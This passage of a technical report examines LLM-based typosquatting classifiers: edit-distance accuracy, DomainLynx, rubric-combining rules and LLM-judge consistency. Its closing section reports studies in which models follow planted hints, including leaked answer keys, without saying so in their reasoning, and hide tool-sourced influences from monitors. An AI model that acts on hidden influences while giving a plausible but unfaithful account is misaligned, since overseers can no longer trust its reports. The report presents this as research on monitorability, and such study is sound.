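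Welch's prompt asks for True or False, so without reasoning mode the first token of the answer is normally the verdict, which leaves little room for written steps. If the prompt asked for the distance after the verdict, the calculation would come too late to affect it. A developer can have the model write the suspected target and the distance before the verdict, or turn on reasoning mode, which still allows a one-word final answer.

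A model that answers Welch's prompt directly probably judges how similar the names look instead of filling in an edit-distance table. This is an inference, since no one has examined what happens inside a model given this prompt. The shortcut may often be good enough, just as people notice the missing "o" in `gogle` without calculating anything.

### Results on open models

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested edit distance directly, giving eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters 200 pairs of English words and 200 pairs of random strings. Each prompt included four solved examples, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right.

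| Model | With reasoning mode | Without reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | not tested |
| Gemma4-31B | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2-31B | 34.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 29.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not tested | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | not tested | 26.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B scored more than twice as high as any other model, although several of the others are larger. DeepSeek's score of zero may not reflect its ability to calculate, because in that setting 37.7% of its answers across the whole benchmark were unreadable, and the setting did not actually stop the model from reasoning.

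Most wrong answers were close to the correct distance. Qwen3.6-27B's answers in reasoning mode were 0.85 too low on average, and about 90% of them fell between 3 too low and 1 too high. An error of 1 would hardly matter for two long, unrelated words, but a typosquatting filter often has to tell a distance of 1 from a distance of 2 or 3. Misspellings of famous brands, which were not among the pairs, may be easier because the two names are nearly identical.

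Larni and colleagues also asked the models to count the characters in a word. Without reasoning or examples, the models' accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. For instance, Gemma4-31B counted 11 letters in "undeclared" instead of 10 after its tokeniser split the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

The models scored high on single-token words even though a single token hides every letter, so hidden letters may not be the whole problem. The models have probably memorised the lengths of common words and make mistakes when they combine several tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could explain part of the decline in scores. Random strings with the same number of tokens were easier, perhaps because their tokens contain fewer characters. Look-alike domains are often unusual spellings that a tokeniser splits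 into several tokens, so they may cause the same kind of error.

Reasoning mode had mixed effects. For words of six or more tokens, accuracy on character counts was 75% with reasoning and 46.2% without it. But reasoning reduced Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at identifying palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when it was given four examples. On edit distance, reasoning mode made little difference for Gemma4-31B or Qwen3.6-27B, though it's unclear whether Gemma4-31B reasoned at all, because the benchmark recorded no reasoning tokens for it on this task. DeepSeek-R1-32B got most of the distances wrong despite using an average of 1,555 reasoning tokens.

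### Results on larger models

No published test seems to cover edit distance on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), which tested larger models on other tasks that depend on individual characters. One task was to work out the final text from a record of keystrokes. Another was to restore text in which similar-looking characters had replaced some of the letters, which resembles the look-alike check in Welch's prompt.

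| Model | Text from keystrokes | Look-alikes restored | Tokens used on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 79% | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 91% | 7,694 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 70% | 1,366 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 77% | 10,151 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 95% | 20% | 619 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 98% | 47% | 3,325 |

The reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could solve the keystroke task, while the other two models could not. Hou and colleagues found that these reasoning models often spell out tokens letter by letter in their reasoning. Restoring look-alikes depended less on reasoning, perhaps because a model can often guess the original word from its context, though a domain name provides much less context.

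These results suggest that a current frontier model with enough tokens to reason could usually calculate the edit distance between two short names. The main objection is then cost, since GPT-5 used about 23 times as many tokens as GPT-4 to restore look-alikes. A domain name is shorter than the texts in that test and should need fewer tokens, but a service that checks millions of names has to pay for the tokens used on each one.

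A model with access to a code tool could instead write and run a short program. That should give the right distance if the program is correct and the model gives it the right domain to compare against. But the model also has to call the tool when it's needed, and there seem to be no published tests of how reliably models do this for look-alike domains. If every input needs the same calculation, it's simpler for the developer's software to do it before calling the model.

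### Calculating the distance in code

Larni and colleagues recommend using an ordinary software library for edit distance. For a typosquatting classifier, the software could work as follows:

1. Split the domain into its name and its ending.
2. Check whether the exact domain is on the list of genuine domains.
3. Find the genuine names with the smallest edit distance from the input.
4. Find any genuine names that appear inside the input.
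5. Pass the matches, distances and differences to the model along with the domain.

The fourth step is necessary because the target with the smallest edit distance can be the wrong one. `apple-support` is eight edits from `apple` but only six from `support`, so if both were on the list, a search by distance alone would rank `support` above `apple`. A search for names inside the input would find both.

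For `apple-support.com`, the model might receive this record: "Contains `apple`. Added text: `-support`. Distance: 8. Exact match on the list: no." It then doesn't have to count letters or remember the real domain, and can focus on what the added text means, which a fixed rule would handle poorly. For example, `pineapple` also contains `apple` and is only four edits away from it, but a model can recognise it as an ordinary word. It can also tell that "support" is a more suspicious addition to a company's name than "pine".

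The facts that software calculates are the same every time and a developer can check them, unlike a distance that the model works out itself. But they don't show who owns a domain. The software would have to look that up separately in registration records, a step that greatly improved models' judgments in Mashood and Nabeel's tests.

It is also unclear how much the distance improves the verdicts, because none of the studies here compares a classifier that receives it with one that doesn't. A strong model may already detect that `gogle` lacks a letter, and any model could give the distance too much weight and flag `duke-energy.com`. A developer can measure the effect by testing the prompt with and without the distance on the same labelled domains.

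### The design of DomainLynx

DomainLynx already divides the work between code and a language model, though it doesn't calculate edit distance. Chiba and colleagues search their database of popular domains with an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of 1,536 numbers so that similar names have similar lists. The software also splits each new domain into labelled parts, so the language model's input identifies, for instance, `example.com` as the real domain in `amazon.com.example.com`. The language model then receives about 100 domains at once and reports only the suspicious ones.

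Code also checks the answers. It rejects a response that has the wrong format, names a domain that wasn't in the input, or gives a supposed target that doesn't exist. The code adds four domains with obvious answers to each batch, such as the genuine `amazon.com` and the fake `amzaon.com`. If the model gets one of them wrong, it has to process the whole batch again.

The table shows each version's recall on the all-fake test set, for typos and for names that copy a brand but change its ending.

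| Model | Type of fake | Model alone | With search | With search and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Typo | 77.8% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Changed ending | 6.4% | 72.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Typo | 89.2% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Changed ending | 50.0% | 76.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | Typo | 90.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | Changed ending | 84.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The search helped most with changed endings, because these fakes contain no misspelling and the model mainly needs to know the genuine domain. It helped less with typos, where the gain was 18.9 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 4.3 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3-70B. The checks helped the two weaker models considerably but GPT-4o hardly at all. They also increased GPT-3.5's processing time from 833 to 1,800 seconds.

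Chiba and colleagues also compared DomainLynx with older rule-based methods on the 2.1 million new names from January 2024. The older methods flagged 80 typosquats and DomainLynx flagged 5,898. Much of this gap arises because the older methods compared names with only the 1,000 most popular domains. But 1,111 of DomainLynx's typosquats imitated domains in that top 1,000, so DomainLynx's longer list doesn't explain the whole gap. Some of the extra names may be false alarms. Chiba and colleagues visited the flagged domains more than a month later and found no clear signs of legitimate services, but security scanners marked only 27.8% of DomainLynx's domains as malicious, similar to the 26.6% for the older methods.

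## How a checklist or rubric becomes a verdict

A checklist produces several answers, and a classifier needs a rule to combine them into a single verdict. If the prompt leaves that rule out, the model has to supply one, often without stating it. Models without reasoning also break rules that the prompt does state. Reasoning almost eliminates this problem when the answers are already known.

### Why a checklist needs a combining rule

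A rubric is a list of criteria for judging something, and a checklist is a rubric with yes-or-no items. The table condenses Welch's checks into six items and applies them to three domains. Other readings are possible because the prompt leaves several checks vague.

| Sign | `go0gle.com` | `apple-support.com` | `google-web.com` |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two edits from a famous domain | Yes | No | No |
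| Look-alike characters | Yes | No | No |
| A swapped, missing or extra character | No | No | No |
| A listed typo pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole name looks or sounds like a famous one | Yes | No | No |
| A deceptive prefix, suffix or ending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signs present | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The verdict on `apple-support.com` is True if any one sign is enough, but False if most of the signs must be present. Welch's prompt includes neither rule, and its closing instruction, to answer False if the model detects no intentional deception, is compatible with both.

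The "any one sign" rule lets false alarms accumulate. If six independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of genuine domains, at least one check will flag 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of them. The "most signs" rule avoids this but misses most combosquats, which spell the brand correctly and so show few of the signs. It also counts overlapping checks as separate evidence. For example, the single zero in `go0gle.com` produces four signs.

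No combining rule can separate `apple-support.com` from `google-web.com`, which Google owns, because the answers for the two domains are identical.

### Four ways to combine criteria

Most research on combining rules concerns rubrics for comparing two responses, A and B. Let xₖ be 1 if criterion k favours A, −1 if it favours B, and 0 if it favours neither. The main rules are:

- Majority: the response that wins on more criteria wins overall.
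- Weighted sum: each criterion has a weight wₖ, and A wins if Σₖ wₖxₖ is above zero. Equal weights give the same result as a majority vote.
- Strict priority: the criteria have a fixed order, and the first one on which the responses differ decides the outcome.
- Dominance, also known as the Pareto rule: A wins only if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. If each response is better on something, there is no winner.

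Suppose A is better on four of five criteria and B is better on the third, so that x = (1, 1, −1, 1, 1). With equal weights, the sum is 0.6 and A wins. If the third criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the sum is −0.2 and B wins. Strict priority favours B only if the third criterion ranks first, and dominance gives no winner.

A classifier that labels one item at a time can use similar rules. For instance, a strict priority rule could clear every domain on a list of genuine domains, whatever the other checks show.

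If a rubric allows a range of weights, a program can check whether it implies a winner. The program computes the smallest and largest values of the score difference between two answers, Σₖ wₖxₖ, over the permitted weights. A winner follows only if both values are on the same side of zero. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, and it loses by the same margin if the weights are reversed, so a rubric that allows both sets of weights doesn't determine a winner.

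A language model can give a verdict that depends on an extra assumption it hasn't declared. Pan and colleagues call such a verdict "silent value completion".

### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called TradeoffBench to test how judges, the models that evaluate responses, combine criteria. The benchmark contains 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks, such as finding the larger of 66 and 11. Its five yes-or-no criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The two are equal in 289 pairs, and the criteria conflict in 1,345.

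In the main test, the judges received only the correct result for each criterion, not the responses themselves, which rules out misreading the responses as a cause of error. The prompt spelled out the dominance rule and required the answer "UNDERDETERMINED" whenever the criteria conflicted. It also banned added weights, priorities and majority votes.

Six open models, run without reasoning, were right on every pair with a dominant response and every equal pair. But each model picked a winner in some of the conflicts. The table also shows how many conflicts had the same winner after Pan and colleagues swapped the positions of A and B.

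| Model | Conflicts with a forbidden winner | Same winner after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0 |

All 577 stable picks went to the response that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned majority rule. None of the 518 conflicts with a tied vote produced a stable pick. This doesn't prove that the models count votes internally, and many of their other picks depended on position. In both versions of 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose whichever response appeared as A. Mistral picked a winner only when the majority favourite appeared as A.

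Pan and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B on all 243 possible combinations of results for five criteria, using three layouts, both orders and three random seeds. On conflicts, the models picked a forbidden winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments without reasoning and in 2 with reasoning. With reasoning, they also got all 3,402 other judgments right, so they weren't simply refusing to choose. Qwen3-8B made one of the two errors by overlooking a criterion. EXAONE made the other when it identified a four-to-one conflict but still picked the option that four criteria favoured.

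When the models didn't use reasoning, the layout of the results made a large difference. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 79.0% of conflicts when the results were a list of labels, but in only 7.8% when they were a table with one row per criterion. The table also worked best for the other two models. It may help a developer when reasoning would make the output too long. Reasoning lengthened the longest answers from 17 tokens to 1,511.

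### Failing to follow a rule and having too little rule

The judges in that test had a complete rule and correct results, so their forbidden picks were failures to apply the rule. Pan and colleagues also ran a test without the rule, in which the judges read the responses themselves. It used 200 conflicts, each presented in both orders, for 400 cases in all.

With the dominance rule in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol didn't pick a winner in any of the 400 conflicts. Qwen3.8-27B picked one in 31 and Qwen3-8B in 84, although both used reasoning. Some of those errors may come from misreading the responses.

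Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and asked GPT-6.1-sol to compare the responses on each criterion and give an overall assessment. It could still answer that the result was undetermined, but it picked a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts (44%). In all 176, its own comparisons showed that the criteria conflicted. It gave a reason for how it weighed the criteria in 52 of these cases and gave none in 119 (29.8% of the 400 conflicts). The other five were ambiguous.

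GPT-6.1-sol was also more likely to pick a winner when a larger majority of criteria favored one side. It did so in 5.4% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66.0% with two against one, and 95.8% with four against one.

These picks are defensible, since majority voting is a sensible default and a request for an overall assessment invites a choice. But a developer who cares most about correctness would want a different default, and in 119 cases the answer contained no sign that the model had used any default. The output format also changed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. A stronger model or more reasoning can fix mistakes in following instructions, but only the developer can decide how much each criterion should count.

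A judge can also apply a complete rule correctly to its own comparisons on each criterion when people would dispute those comparisons. Pan and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They selected 23 pairs on which all four people reported the same conflict between criteria. GPT-6.1-sol was given the dominance rule but named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. Each winner followed from the model's own comparisons, which differed from the human ones.

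People disagree with one another in the same way. When Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to each person's own ratings, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied it to the average ratings of the other three people, it contradicted the person's preference in 28.8%.

TradeoffBench doesn't test how models label single items, so it can't show how a model would combine the signs in Welch's prompt. If the model counted signs the way the six open judges seemed to count criteria, it would answer False for `apple-support.com`, even though the prompt lists that domain as an example of typosquatting. Adding a sentence to the prompt that says any one sign is enough would remove the ambiguity.

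### Schematic adherence

Most rubrics in use have no verified results for each criterion, but researchers can still check whether a judge's overall verdicts are consistent with its own scores on the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this called schematic adherence.

They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from users. Each judge compared a model's response with a baseline response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Software converted all six judgments to a scale from 1 to 5. Let fᵢⱼ be the score for criterion j in judgment i, and oᵢ the overall verdict. A linear regression finds the weights βⱼ that best predict the verdicts:

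oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. If ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict, the share of the variation that the scores explain is:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σᵢ (oᵢ − ō)²

A second regression adds the squares and products of the scores, to allow for criteria that interact. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values. A value of 1 means that the scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they are no better than always guessing the average. These values follow from the published shares of unexplained variation:

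| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

A low value shows that an operator couldn't reproduce the judge's verdicts by applying one set of fixed weights to its scores.

A low R² doesn't prove that the judge ignored the rubric. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the domain of the request, so the right weights could change between requests. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the requests and entirely on style for the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, the best regression gives each a weight of 0.5 and R² is only 0.5, even though every verdict follows exactly from one criterion. Unreadable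 answers can lower R² further, because the software recorded them as "no preference".

A high value doesn't prove adherence either. The judge writes its scores and its verdict in the same answer, so a general impression of the response could shape all of them. The scores would then predict the verdict well even if the judge never assessed the criteria separately. The same study shows signs of a shared impression, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Some of that correlation may instead arise because good responses tend to be both correct and complete.

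An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and also found considerable overlap. The model's scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on a single underlying factor.

Rankings can conceal the problem because they summarise many verdicts, and errors in individual verdicts can cancel out. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess, and after that conversion the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. This cancelling is little help to the operator of a classifier, who has to act on each verdict separately.

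A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats low adherence as a bias and measures its size as √(1 − R²). This is 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and about 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B at its lowest. The paper then adds random noise to the scores to limit the effect of the bias. By this measure, a judge that sensibly changes its weights from one request to the next would also count as biased.

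The weights a regression finds also depend on whose scores go into it. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicted the verdicts of 19 judges from 87 attributes of the responses. Harmfulness had 5.7 times the weight of an average attribute when the prediction used each judge's own scores for the attributes, but 2.5 times when it used the majority's scores.

### Reversing the scale

A rubric often attaches numbers to descriptions, such as "5 = Excellent". If a judge follows the descriptions, reversing the numbers should not change its assessment. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven judges on each of five benchmarks.

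Kim and colleagues changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", reversed the other levels to match, and left the criteria alone. To compare the results, they converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale with s_min + s_max − s, which is 6 − s on a five-point scale. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so they also ran the normal version twice. They measured bias as the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between the normal and reversed runs.

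The table gives results for six of the judges on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Agreement when repeated | Agreement when reversed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
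| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

The repeated run is essential because the reversed scores alone make Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally robust. Gemma repeats its own scores almost perfectly, so the reversal accounts for far more of its disagreement than of GPT-5.4's. The difference between the reversed and repeated runs was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30.

Six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring a summary's consistency with its source and most affected when scoring its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a criterion is more robust when the judge can check it against something outside the response. Safety is an exception, because it was one of the most affected criteria despite being fairly explicit.

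Averaging the normal and converted scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. On three benchmarks where the judge's scores decide which of two responses is better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. Some of that gain may come from fewer ties, since averages are less often equal. The method doubles the number of requests.

The audit didn't cover yes-or-no verdicts, so its results don't apply directly to Welch's True and False labels. The results would matter if a developer replaced those labels with a risk score from 1 to 10. A similar test for a yes-or-no classifier would be to ask whether the domain is genuine instead of whether it is a typosquat, and see whether the verdicts reverse.

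### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

A judge that follows every written criterion may still disagree with human raters, who can bring their own conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three fast language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with human labels on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. It also included two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

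On all seven test sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among Jev and the three language models, but 0.31 between them and the labels. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The gap in scores was widest for essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their judgments in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4.2% of theirs there. The language models matched the human label in 14% to 30% of cases, while an individual rater matched the average of the other raters in 51%.

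The raters may have shared conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top level. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors. The Decider's result is evidence against the explanation, since it reached 51.0% on the essays with the same written criteria. Researchers could test the explanation by giving those criteria to untrained readers, or by adding sample essays for each level to the judges' prompts.

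Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's most confident errors on the graded test sets and found that 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. A developer who asks several models to vote on a domain could therefore get a unanimous wrong verdict.

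### Scoring items separately and combining them in code

One way to guarantee that the combining rule is followed is to keep it out of the prompt. The model answers each item, and ordinary code turns the answers into a verdict. Pan and colleagues give code for the dominance rule that needs only four lines. For typosquatting, the code could apply these rules in order and stop at the first one that fits:

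1. Return False if the exact domain is on the list of genuine domains.
2. Return True if the domain contains a famous name and the model judges the added text deceptive.
3. Return True if the domain is within two edits of a famous name and the model judges the difference a likely imitation.
4. Return False in all other cases.

The first rule clears `google-web.com` if the list includes it, and the second flags `apple-support.com`. If the software saved the model's answers, the developer can later change the order or the limits and recompute old verdicts without calling the model again.

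The code can also leave some cases undecided. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rate conversations on four criteria. They allowed each criterion a weight between 20% and 40%, so a response that wins on three criteria has at least 60% of the weight and beats one that wins on the fourth. This settled 756 comparisons that dominance had left open. The verdicts that relied on this weight range contradicted people's overall preferences in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for dominance.

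#### Evidence for separate scoring

*Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) argues that a single item is a simpler question than an overall score, which requires the judge to weigh many things at once. Its score is the share of yes-or-no items that a response passes. Separate answers also make disagreements easier to trace. *SESSE* (2026) points out that a person or a second model can recheck one item without repeating the whole judgment.

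Checklists can make judges more consistent with each other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, a model wrote five to eight specific criteria for each question, weighted from 1 to 3, and every judge used the same list. The correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 with a few abstract dimensions to 0.82 with the checklist. The judges were also models, though, and models can agree because they share the same errors.

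On some tasks, models also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, a model's yes-or-no verdict matched a human reviewer's on 89.9% of criteria, and two human reviewers matched each other on 89.6%. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), replacing one human rater with a model did not reduce agreement within the group on 91 of 103 criteria for scoring students' answers. The best model setup varied, however, so the study recommends first checking the model's ratings against human ratings for each task and criterion.

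#### Evidence against it

Models can differ in strictness even when they answer the same yes-or-no items. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol applied the same five-item checklist to 1,400 simulated patent examinations. They agreed on whether an examination met at least four items in 71.7% of cases. Claude passed about 98% of the examinations at that threshold, and the published counts imply that GPT passed about 70%. Both models identified the same main weakness, that the reasoning about novelty borrowed from the separate test for obviousness, but GPT penalised it more often.

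Splitting a judgment into parts can also make it harder to see what the whole answer lacks. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether a reference text supports an answer. One broke the answer into separate claims, and the other applied a rubric to the whole answer. On the ASQA dataset, the whole-answer rubric was more accurate for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, and used fewer tokens. Its advantage was concentrated in partly supported answers. On a second dataset, judging claim by claim was at least as accurate for every judge.

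The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a similar finding from other work. Judges with a detailed rubric for the whole response did better on tasks that required completeness, because a list of small items can make a general omission harder to notice. For a domain name, this would matter if several weak signs were suspicious only in combination. A developer could add one item about the domain as a whole.

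Moving the rule into code doesn't make the answers to the items more accurate. On new pairs from MultiPref, Pan and colleagues compared judges that gave both criterion results and a verdict with judges that gave only criterion results. Agreement with human ratings, averaged so that each type of result counted equally, was 51.7% with the verdict and 52.2% without it for GPT-6.1-sol, and 50.7% and 50.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. These differences are well within the margin of error. In a separate test on 700 pairs, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in seven verdicts, which code corrected, while Qwen3.8-27B never broke it. With a strong reasoning model, the main benefit of code is therefore an explicit rule and a record of how each verdict was reached.

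Judging each criterion in a separate request also costs more. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, it cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric in one request.

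## How to tell which rule a model applied

To find out which rule a model applied, you can change the input or the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. Asking the model is simpler but less reliable, because models' explanations often leave out things that changed their answers. The first method can still miss a rule if another rule leads to the same verdict.

### Plausible reasons and causes

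Suppose Welch's classifier also gave reasons and answered, "True, because `gogle.com` is one edit from `google.com`." The edit distance is correct, and a security analyst would probably accept the explanation. But the model may have answered True because the prompt lists `gogle.com` as an example of a fake. An explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

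An explanation that the model writes after its verdict cannot have caused that verdict. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but the model might have given the same answer without that reasoning.

A feature affected a verdict if changing only that feature would have changed the verdict. Researchers can use this to test a model's explanations by adding a feature to the prompt, selecting the cases in which it changed the verdict, and checking whether the explanations mention it.

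### Experiments with planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to reasoning problems, such as an answer attributed to an authority. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that these features significantly shifted the models' answers and that the written reasoning never mentioned them.

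In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning models may still acknowledge such influences more often than ordinary models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that in a similar test, R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

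Young extended the Anthropic test to 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested answer after one of the five hints given in words. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Source of the suggested answer | Acknowledged |
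|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The key of an automated grader | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Each model answered each version only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to acknowledge.

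The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. A second method, which combined a keyword search with three other judges, put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model doesn't admit relying on the professor's opinion. The hints' wording matters too. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and R1 scored 74.8% with them, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

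A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A developer who saves only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a stricter standard. They gave 15 open models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. The share of all answers that follow the clue without recording this decision is:

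hidden influence = share that follow the clue × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

For example, if half of the answers follow the clue and 60% of those record the decision, the hidden share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference. A typosquatting classifier that looks up registration records through a tool might have the same problem, although the clues tested concerned preferences rather than evidence.

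Recent commercial models can also follow a hint without mentioning it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave 11 models questions they could normally answer, with a wrong answer planted as a hint in the surrounding text. They measured how often each model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

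### Whether models can state their own rules

A planted hint tests whether a model's explanation includes one known influence. Asking the model to state the whole rule behind its classifications is a harder test.

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) gave models short strings of words labelled True or False according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to label new strings and then state the rule. The researchers tested each model on the three types of rule it applied best, and included altered strings, such as misspellings, to check that its labels fitted the rule. GPT-4 labelled 93% of the altered strings correctly and stated the rule correctly in 72% of cases. For GPT-3, the figures were 90% and 7%. After fine-tuning on ten types of rule, GPT-3 labelled well but never stated the rule correctly.

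A correct statement of a rule doesn't prove that the model used it. A model that flags strings containing "lizard" might also flag a made-up word such as "zyrpluk", and no one would notice unless a test included that word. A model could also infer the rule from the labelled examples in its prompt, as any reader could, without any access to its own processing.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids the second problem. Researchers fine-tuned models to weigh several attributes in choices such as which apartment to buy. They asked the models to report the weights without making a choice, and compared the reports with weights estimated from 5,000 actual choices. They concluded that models can describe how they make such choices.

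A model may break a rule that it has just stated. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much of a drawing must be a given color for the object to count as that color, then asked them the color of partly filled drawings. In one case, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50% and described an apple as mostly white, but called it red. It broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical color.

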